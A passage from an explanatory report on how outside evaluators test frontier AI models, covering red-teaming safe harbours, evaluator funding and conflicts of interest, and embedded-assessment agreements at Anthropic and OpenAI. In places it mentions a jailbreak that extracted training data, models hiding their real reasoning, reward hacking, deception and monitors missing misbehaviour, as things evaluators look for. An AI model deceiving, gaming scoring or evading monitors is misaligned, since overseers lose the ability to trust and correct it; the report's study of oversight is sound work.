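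This wording binds only the companies that adopt it, and its publication does not show that any leading AI developer has done so. The 2024 and 2025 reviews are too old to establish what each developer permits in late 2026. Before starting, a tester should look for the banner, read the product's current terms and save a dated copy, since the terms may change before the company objects.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone affected

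A safe harbour works better if testers have an agreed way to report what they find. In software security, the tester normally tells the company, gives it time to fix the flaw and then publishes. In 2023, for example, researchers discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reveal personal details from its training data. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

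AI flaws often affect more than one company. A jailbreak written for one chatbot may work on several others, and hundreds of products may use the same underlying model. A tester who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed, but posting the prompt online helps attackers as well as developers.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and others, makes three proposals. Testers would use a standard report form and follow common rules of conduct, which would make flaws easier to reproduce and rank by urgency. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and include a legal safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone who needs it, including the developers of similar models and the companies that build on them.

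The housing researcher would especially benefit from the second proposal, because a programme limited to security might reject her findings as out of scope and leave her unprotected. But a 90-day wait makes less sense for bias than for a security flaw. Revealing that a chatbot gives worse advice to people with certain names does not help anyone attack it, and tenants who use it have reason to want to know sooner.

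### Would bad actors claim to be researchers?

Developers can object that someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be red teaming, and that the company might then hesitate to ban him.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what testers did rather than how they describe themselves. A court or reviewer would look at the evidence afterwards to see whether the tester reported the flaw, kept it confidential and avoided harming anyone. Otherwise, the safe harbour would not apply, and the company could sue as before. Existing criminal laws would apply in any case. This is a good answer for a promise not to sue, which gives a would-be poisoner very little because he has much more to fear from the police than from a lawsuit over terms of service.

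The answer is weaker for account bans, because the company has to act before it knows what the user will do with the model's output. A tester and a criminal may send identical prompts, and by the time a reviewer can learn which of them will file a report, the criminal has the instructions. A criminal could also report one jailbreak to look respectable and keep a better one. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is telling the two apart without placing a notable burden on developers.

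Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own API keys (codes that identify who is using the service), so the developer could trace misuse to it and hold it responsible. The National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that already distributes developers' credits to researchers, could help select the organisations. Meta has used a similar arrangement for social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. But a developer might accept only a few friendly partners, which would exclude independent journalists, campaign groups and people like Southen. If a company won't share control, Longpre and colleagues propose that it let banned researchers appeal, preferably to independent reviewers.

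The choice between these options should depend on what the test might reveal. Advance approval makes sense for tests involving biological weapons, where a single accurate answer could be dangerous. It is hard to justify for the housing test, because biased advice about apartments wouldn't help a criminal. For that test, the developer could let the researcher continue, review her account if its software flags it, and restore her access if she had followed the rules. Self-harm advice is closer to the housing test, since the researcher needs to know whether the chatbot gives it and can leave the most dangerous details out of her report.

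## Who pays and selects the testers, and whom the public believes

A safe harbour protects people who test without an invitation, but it doesn't address invited testers' dependence on the developer. The developer chooses them, decides what they can see, and may pay them, supply their computing credits or hire their staff. These testers can work honestly and still produce results that favour the company.

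### How honest testing can become biased

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can bias the published results even if nobody changes a number. Suppose five evaluators use different methods to estimate how often a safeguard fails. The true rate is 10 per cent, and their estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the five will on average be about 6.5 per cent, which is 1.16 standard deviations below the true rate. If the developer keeps hiring the evaluator whose method gives the lowest figures, the public will tend to see about 6.5 per cent instead of 10. This bias depends on the differences coming from the methods, because past results would not help the developer choose if the differences were due to luck.

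Evaluators also want to be invited back. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He believes this leads to short testing periods and limited access through the API. An evaluator may therefore accept a test too short to answer the question or describe an ambiguous result mildly. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in admitted that a similar concern had affected some of their drafting.

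Free computing credits can influence which studies take place. Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Academics therefore rely on partnerships with companies, which affects the questions they ask. Readers would find this bias hard to detect, because every published study could be accurate even if the studies most awkward for companies never took place.

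Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. According to Hatheway, nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in a fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR has to compete directly with developers for staff because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. An evaluator's employee who hopes to work for a developer one day has a reason not to antagonise it. That motive is plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone has acted on it.

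Evaluators also need insiders who will talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could lose information even with their formal access unchanged.

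The market has few large customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in the same article whether an auditor's business would dry up after an unfavourable report. An accountant who loses a client can look for another among thousands of companies, but a firm that specialises in testing the most advanced models before release has only a handful of possible clients, all of whom can read its report on the previous one.

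### Nonprofits, companies and campaign groups

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It takes no payment from AI companies, though it uses their models for free. METR states on its website that it also cannot take donations made or directed by employees of companies that develop frontier models. According to Barnes, several developers let METR use their models for free for general research that is not tied to any evaluation.

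METR's donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to CNBC, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay the commitments over several years, while the 2024 figure comes from a tax filing for a single year. Still, METR clearly has much more money than before, though it has fewer than 50 full-time staff and the companies it examines employ thousands.

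Donations can create a bias in the other direction. METR says on its website that its mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and that humanity could lose control of AI systems. People who give money for this purpose may be more interested in evidence of danger than in a reassuring result. METR therefore has reasons both to avoid offending developers and to keep its donors concerned, and these pressures may not cancel out in a given report.

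A nonprofit may also depend heavily on one donor. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and runs tests of mathematical ability, lists grants from the foundation Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026 on its *Funders* page. Epoch AI would find it hard to replace a donor that gives this much, but a developer that disliked a test score could not end the funding.

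Commercial evaluators have raised large sums too. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) announced a $40 million investment in his company, Vals AI, which tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. The venture-capital firm a16z led the round, which valued the company at $400 million. CNBC reports that Vals had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year.

Some of Vals's customers are businesses deciding which model to buy, and they have good reason to want accurate scores. But Krishnan also says that developers lack a credible way to show that their models are improving, and presents Vals as a solution. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals's results in documents about their own models, perhaps because the results are reliable, flattering, or both. Krishnan does not say how much of Vals's revenue comes from developers, which would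 help readers judge.

Vals keeps its test questions private, which protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a critique of private evaluators such as Scale AI, argues that financial incentives and conflicts of interest can be a problem, and that evaluations may be biased even when the evaluator acts in good faith. An evaluator's own experts write the questions and mark the answers, so their preferences can affect the scores without outsiders noticing.

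Other firms work more closely with developers. One is Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that eleven recent system cards name the company as an evaluator. Gray Swan plans to spend part of the $40m on strengthening its relationships with leading developers. This is an ordinary business plan, but Gray Swan needs the goodwill of the firms whose products it tries to break.

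Anthropic has chosen to pay one of its embedded evaluators itself. Staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, will test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said the work was too urgent to wait for a better arrangement and that money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing embedded work with METR and other nonprofits that would use their own funds. Accenture could afford to lose this contract more easily than a small firm, but a large consultancy may have other business with the same developer, which readers would also need to know about.

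Campaign groups such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate don't depend on developers' goodwill, but they have an incentive to find problems. A report that a chatbot behaved well would attract little press coverage and would not help a campaign for a new law. A group can favour prompts that are likely to make a chatbot fail, even if all the answers it reports are real.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

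None of this shows how much dependence changes results. The best causal evidence comes from factories in India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with Gujarat's environmental regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. Each factory in the study hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, take pollution readings and report them to the regulator. As safeguards, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

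The safeguards did not work. Regulators, auditors and factory managers all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping readings.

The researchers identified 473 eligible factories around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 in the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one, with four changes:

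- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

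Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups. The clearest example is suspended particles, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93 per cent of factories as within the limit, but the rechecks found only 41 per cent within it. Auditors were especially likely to report figures slightly below the limit.

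| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75 to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, all pollutants (standard deviations) | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but it did not eliminate them.

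The same firms reported differently when the terms of their work changed, so the difference was not only due to more honest firms joining the new system. Some firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, which let Duflo and colleagues compare each firm with itself. A firm's auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit if the factory was in the new system.

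Accurate reports also led factories to pollute less, mainly where a bad report was likely to have serious consequences. About six months after the final audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, and almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The regulator's habits help explain this pattern. It rarely closed a factory or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but it often did so when pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

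The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, since reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But it began on the same date for every auditor, so something else that changed then could explain the jump. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no rechecks, and could still attract customers with a reputation for leniency if assignment weren't random.

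The researchers tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. In January 2015, the regulator adopted random assignment and rechecks, according to 3ie, a funder of the trial.

### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries, although they believe that every market for third-party audits has the same basic conflict. The 80 per cent reduction can't be used as a forecast for AI. Many auditors in Gujarat seem to have made up their readings, while critics of AI evaluation mostly worry about subtler effects, such as cautious wording and tests that nobody ran. Rechecking the published numbers would not reveal either.

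Rechecks are also harder to arrange for AI. An engineering college could measure the same chimney for the same pollutant with the same technique and compare the result with a legal limit. A second AI evaluator could repeat a test that used a fixed set of questions, but two honest red teams may find completely different flaws, so a mismatch would not show that either had done poor work. Many AI risks also have no agreed limit against which to judge the result.

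Random assignment would face a shortage of evaluators. In Gujarat, more firms volunteered than the trial needed. A few dozen organisations worldwide test AI, and perhaps only a few of them are qualified to test a model for biological risks. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complicated fields an auditor might stay with the same client for longer than a year.

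The biggest difference is that the Gujarat audits were required by law. A factory that failed to submit one risked closure, so it could not just send away an auditor it disliked. An AI developer that invites evaluators voluntarily can decline the one it is assigned or stop inviting them.

In the Gujarat trial, experience and good character did not keep auditors accurate under the old terms, and many of the same firms did much better under the new ones. An AI evaluator's reputation is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, and it also matters who chose the evaluator, who paid and whether anyone repeated the work. METR refuses payment, which removes one of the pressures that the Gujarat reform removed, but the developer can still choose another evaluator next time. Under Anthropic's contract with Faculty, Anthropic both chooses the evaluator and pays it.

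### Meta's election studies

In 2020, a group of academics joined Meta's own researchers to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US election. The academics took no money from Meta but could not work without its permission. The team published its first four papers in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics proposed the questions and study designs, and the rules allowed Meta to reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. Meta could not censor the findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the text.

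The project also had its own observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings, conducted dozens of interviews and read its internal documents. He judged the research rigorous, carefully checked and ethical, but he called the project "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model for others. Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, interviewed him about the conditions he thinks truly independent research must meet.

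| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| The company is not the only source of money | Meta paid for the study, though the academics accepted none of its money |
| The researchers have the raw data | They could check the code and watch Meta's staff run it, but had no raw data on individual users |
| They can learn how the platform works from people inside | They learned a great deal, but possibly not everything they needed |
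| They can decide which work comes first | The two sides decided together, with guidance from Meta |

The first two conditions conflicted in practice. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them use the raw data. This group refused to do so to stay financially independent, so Meta's researchers had to handle the data for them. An AI evaluator could also have to choose between financial independence and fuller access.

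Wagner saw one example of how needing a company's permission can limit research even when no one openly forbids it. The academics on one paper wanted data on who followed whom, and understood that Meta had refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data after all, and explained that another team on the project had a different kind. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but probably wouldn't mention other available data. He could not tell whether that had happened here or whether there had been a misunderstanding.

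The order of publication raises a similar doubt. Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments that changed people's feeds or had them leave the platform for a time. They had also told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to find large effects. The resulting headlines suggested that Facebook had not done much harm to politics. An innocent explanation is that experiments are quicker to analyse and editors at leading journals like them. But Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* listed only six of the 17 planned papers up to December 2024. The first few had much more influence on the public debate than their share of the project would suggest.

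A later dispute concerned what the experiment had tested. One of the first papers, by Guess and others, compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People with the algorithmic feed saw less material from untrustworthy sources. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm after the election to reduce false claims of voter fraud. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so for part of that time the "usual" feed used the temporary algorithm.

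Bagchi and colleagues calculated that the emergency measures had cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent, according to University College Dublin, where the senior author works. By March 2021, Facebook had returned to its earlier practice. The critics could accept that the random assignment had worked, because the comparison could be correct for the feed people had that autumn and still mislead readers about their feed the rest of the time.

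Even an honest AI evaluator with final say over its report could make the same mistake if a developer temporarily tightened its filters during a test. To prevent this, the evaluator would need a record of every change the developer made to the system during the test, and would have to tell readers about any that affected the result.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

Wagner thinks Meta's researchers wanted outside partners mainly because academics, policymakers and the public would take the findings more seriously. A developer that announces an independent evaluation gains the same credibility, even if the terms of the evaluation don't justify it.

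Meta then used some of that credibility when Nick Clegg, a senior executive, said that the four papers added to evidence that Facebook's main features did not, on their own, cause harmful political polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed that Clegg had gone beyond the findings. Wagner expected Clegg's claims to have little effect on journalists and politicians, who already distrusted Meta. He was less sure about people who follow the news only occasionally and see a headline about independent researchers clearing Facebook. The project had not measured these effects.

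General surveys about AI don't show whom people would believe. Hatheway cites a global survey by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54 per cent of respondents were wary of AI, and argues that independent evaluation would build confidence. It may, but the survey result isn't evidence for this. Respondents might be wary because of jobs, privacy or a chatbot's mistakes, and could distrust a government tester as much as a company. A global average also doesn't show what Americans think.

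To find out whom Americans believe, a pollster would have to ask separately about a company's own staff, a federal agency, a university, a nonprofit that relies on donations and a firm that the company pays. "Independent experts" is a poor substitute for the last three, because the phrase sounds reassuring and hides how they are funded. The poll should also ask separately who *should* test AI and whose results the respondent would believe, since someone may want the government to do the testing and still doubt that it would do it well.

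An experiment could measure how disclosing who paid for a safety report affects whether people believe it. Researchers would randomly assign people to groups whose reports differed only in the sentence about funding. One group might read that the developer paid, another that donors paid while the developer supplied free access, and a third nothing about money. Half of each group would see a report that found a serious danger, and the other half a report that found none. If disclosure helps people judge evidence, it should reduce their belief in a developer-funded report mainly when the report is favourable, because a company has little reason to pay for a false finding against itself. If a campaign group paid, readers should be more careful about the alarming report.

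The Gujarat figures show how much readers may need to discount favourable reports because of how auditors are paid. Under the old system, auditors reported 93 of every 100 particle readings as within the limit, while rechecks suggest that only 41 were. Even if auditors correctly passed all 41, the other 52 favourable readings, or 56 per cent of the 93, would have been wrong.

Public distrust was therefore justified in Gujarat, but it also affected honest auditors. The regulator thought the audits so inaccurate that it reviewed them largely as a formality, so an auditor who took honest readings under the old system had little chance of being believed or having any effect. AI evaluators who do careful work on a developer's terms also risk being disbelieved or ignored, and they can reduce that risk by publishing the terms. METR's conflict-of-interest policy and donor list let readers check where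 its money comes from, but readers also need to know what each developer allowed it to publish.

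## What evaluators may see and publish under their agreements

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements that bring outside evaluators into their offices. The parties had trouble agreeing on what those evaluators could say afterwards. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, cites an unnamed person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open in them.

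A fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Suppose a company rewards a model during training for keeping its written reasoning short. A competitor might want to copy the method, and an evaluator would want to know whether the training taught the model to leave out its real reasons.

Both companies had made public promises on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would follow, and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

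### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic set out three tiers of access for evaluators on 15 October. In the first, evaluators carry out narrowly defined investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. The third adds access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as the second.

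METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have office space, Anthropic hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks (the danger that a model won't do what its developer intends).

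Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic worries that the design could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, as METR does. It says it will generally try to share design details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. An evaluator could need such details to judge, for example, whether people will still be able to read a future model's reasoning, which may depend on whether the model reasons in words at all.

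SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

Clubic lists four things Anthropic expects of embedded evaluation: specialist expertise, independence from the company, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Independence means owning no shares in Anthropic and not relying on it for money or operations. METR's agreement largely meets these requirements. SecureBio lacks the freedom to publish, and Faculty, the Accenture business, receives money from Anthropic.

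Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank has to let its examiners in, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said the work would also support its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the announcements at length.

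Apollo will check whether OpenAI can support the four claims about subversion listed in the first section, including that training did not reward it. Apollo plans one report on what training rewarded and another on testing, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversive reasoning. Apollo summarises its October essay on the subject as calling for "persistent, deep access", but the pilot lasts four months.

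METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.) METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would test the monitors.

Transluce will study whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task.

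Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to an independent check.

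The table compares the three agreements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people; duration unclear | Six people for four months | On-site team for six weeks from early December |
| Models and documents | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, minus customer data, legally privileged material and model design | For the first stage: selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; raw reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents |
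| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else | Pre-approved researchers |
| Payment | None; METR takes no money from AI companies | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who approves the team | Anthropic chose METR; its say over individuals is unclear | OpenAI chose Apollo; its say over individuals is unclear | OpenAI approves each person |
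| Redaction rights | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to describe redactions | METR can object publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Transluce can say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
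| Appeal | Public challenge | Apollo can ask to speak to more staff; other routes unclear | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee, which Transluce can also approach directly |

When evaluators are allowed to describe a redaction, readers can better judge how much to rely on what remains, although they still cannot see the missing evidence. For example, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR disclosed that it had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. It also tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

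Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* makes a similar promise about access. Transluce can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. The final report will state what Transluce requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected the conclusions. Readers will see each refusal, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse few requests.

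### What employees tell Apollo

Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor stopped working for part of a training run. Apollo could ask OpenAI for an attestation, or look for the gap in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declined and the logs were unavailable, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer had said.

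The clause has a reasonable purpose. An employee can misremember or pass on a rumour, and a formal statement commits the company to an answer. But some information exists only in people's memories, such as why a manager ignored a warning, and OpenAI has the most control over that information. By asking for an attestation, Apollo also reveals to OpenAI what it has heard. If only a few employees knew about the broken monitor, the company might be able to guess who had mentioned it.

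### Results on unreleased models

Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If OpenAI's tests caught 90 of 100 deceptive answers from a released model but only 40 of 100 from an unreleased one, Transluce could publish only the first result. Readers might then conclude that the tests work well, even though they miss most of the unreleased model's deceptive answers.

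This restriction is serious because a model can do damage before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings without redactions. In the example, people who oversee the company would therefore learn that the tests had missed 60 deceptive answers. Outsiders still could not tell whether the committee acted on the finding. Transluce has the right to say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it is unclear from its announcement whether it could give the same warning about results from an internal-only model.

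### The dismissals at OpenAI

About six weeks before it announced the four assessors, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his answer that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really fired him for spending months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as implying that he had leaked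 intellectual property, and he denies doing so.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". OpenAI did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

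Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had parted with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and Korbak says it gave him nothing in writing. The accounts agree that contact with outside evaluators was part of the dispute, but disagree about whether it broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals.

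The three employees warned that their former colleagues were now afraid. This is plausible even if OpenAI had good cause to fire METR's main contact, because employees who don't know what he did wrong have a reason to tell evaluators as little as possible.

An assessment can suffer badly when company staff hold back information. A small team can't read every transcript from a large training run, and company documents contain only what somebody chose to write down. An engineer who mentions that a monitor tends to fail on long tasks can save the team weeks of searching. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

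### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

The November terms fall short of "employee-like access", and Transluce says so about its own pilot. Von Arx objected that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

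Mother Jones objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. Some variation makes sense, since a study of training runs needs different records from a study of tests. But the variation also makes it harder to tell whether an assessor found no problem because there was none or because the assessor could not look for one.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, answered that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

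Some evidence supports the claim that access will deepen. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz considers the four assessors good choices and is glad the work is happening, but he too concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's commitment.

The claim about standards is less convincing. No government or official body had set standards for embedding, but evaluators had published detailed conditions in September and October, before OpenAI announced its terms.

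### Checking the agreements against the evaluators' conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five minimum conditions on 18 September. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Other signatories work for evaluators that stood to gain from better access, among them Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for:

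- independent evaluators with full editorial control and no pay that depends on their findings;
- several evaluators with different views and expertise, covering a range of risks;
- openness about methods, findings and terms, with time-limited redactions for a few purposes and unfiltered communication with the company's board;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
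- access equal to that of highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the letter's standard. Its main shortfall is that it does not let METR see model design. The letter makes no exception for a company's own secrets in what evaluators may see, though it would let the company redact critical intellectual property from the public report. SecureBio lacks full editorial control because Anthropic must approve what it publishes.

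Transluce meets the condition on contact with the board and has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to remove any "non-public information". That category is much wider than the letter allows, and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models departs from the letter even more. Apollo's attestation clause also conflicts with the letter, which calls on companies to limit confidentiality agreements and let evaluators speak to staff candidly and one to one.

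OpenAI chose several evaluators, which meets the second condition, but all four are initially working on alignment and safeguards. Under these agreements, nobody is assessing how ChatGPT affects distressed users or teenagers, even though OpenAI's records contain much of the evidence.

METR issued its own conditions in October, the day before Anthropic announced its agreement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Ideally, it wanted outsiders testing unreleased models to have the same access to code, including training code, and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR has said its report on Anthropic will describe the limits on its work. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment there would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Apollo's rules on staff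 contact would not meet METR's request for private interviews if employees outside the approved list wanted to talk.

The Forum's older standard, AEF-1, includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. One clause bars the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and another requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

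The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the checklist can miss important conflicts of interest. It covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they recently did or may soon. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. One evaluator in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosure page, where METR reported the job talks even though that question didn't require it.

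Bak-Coleman also points out that the clause on control mentions only the developer under evaluation. A competitor could control the evaluator without breaking that clause, though AEF-1 would require disclosure of any shares the competitor held. His example is Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and later agreed to assess OpenAI. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or whether it still holds the shares.

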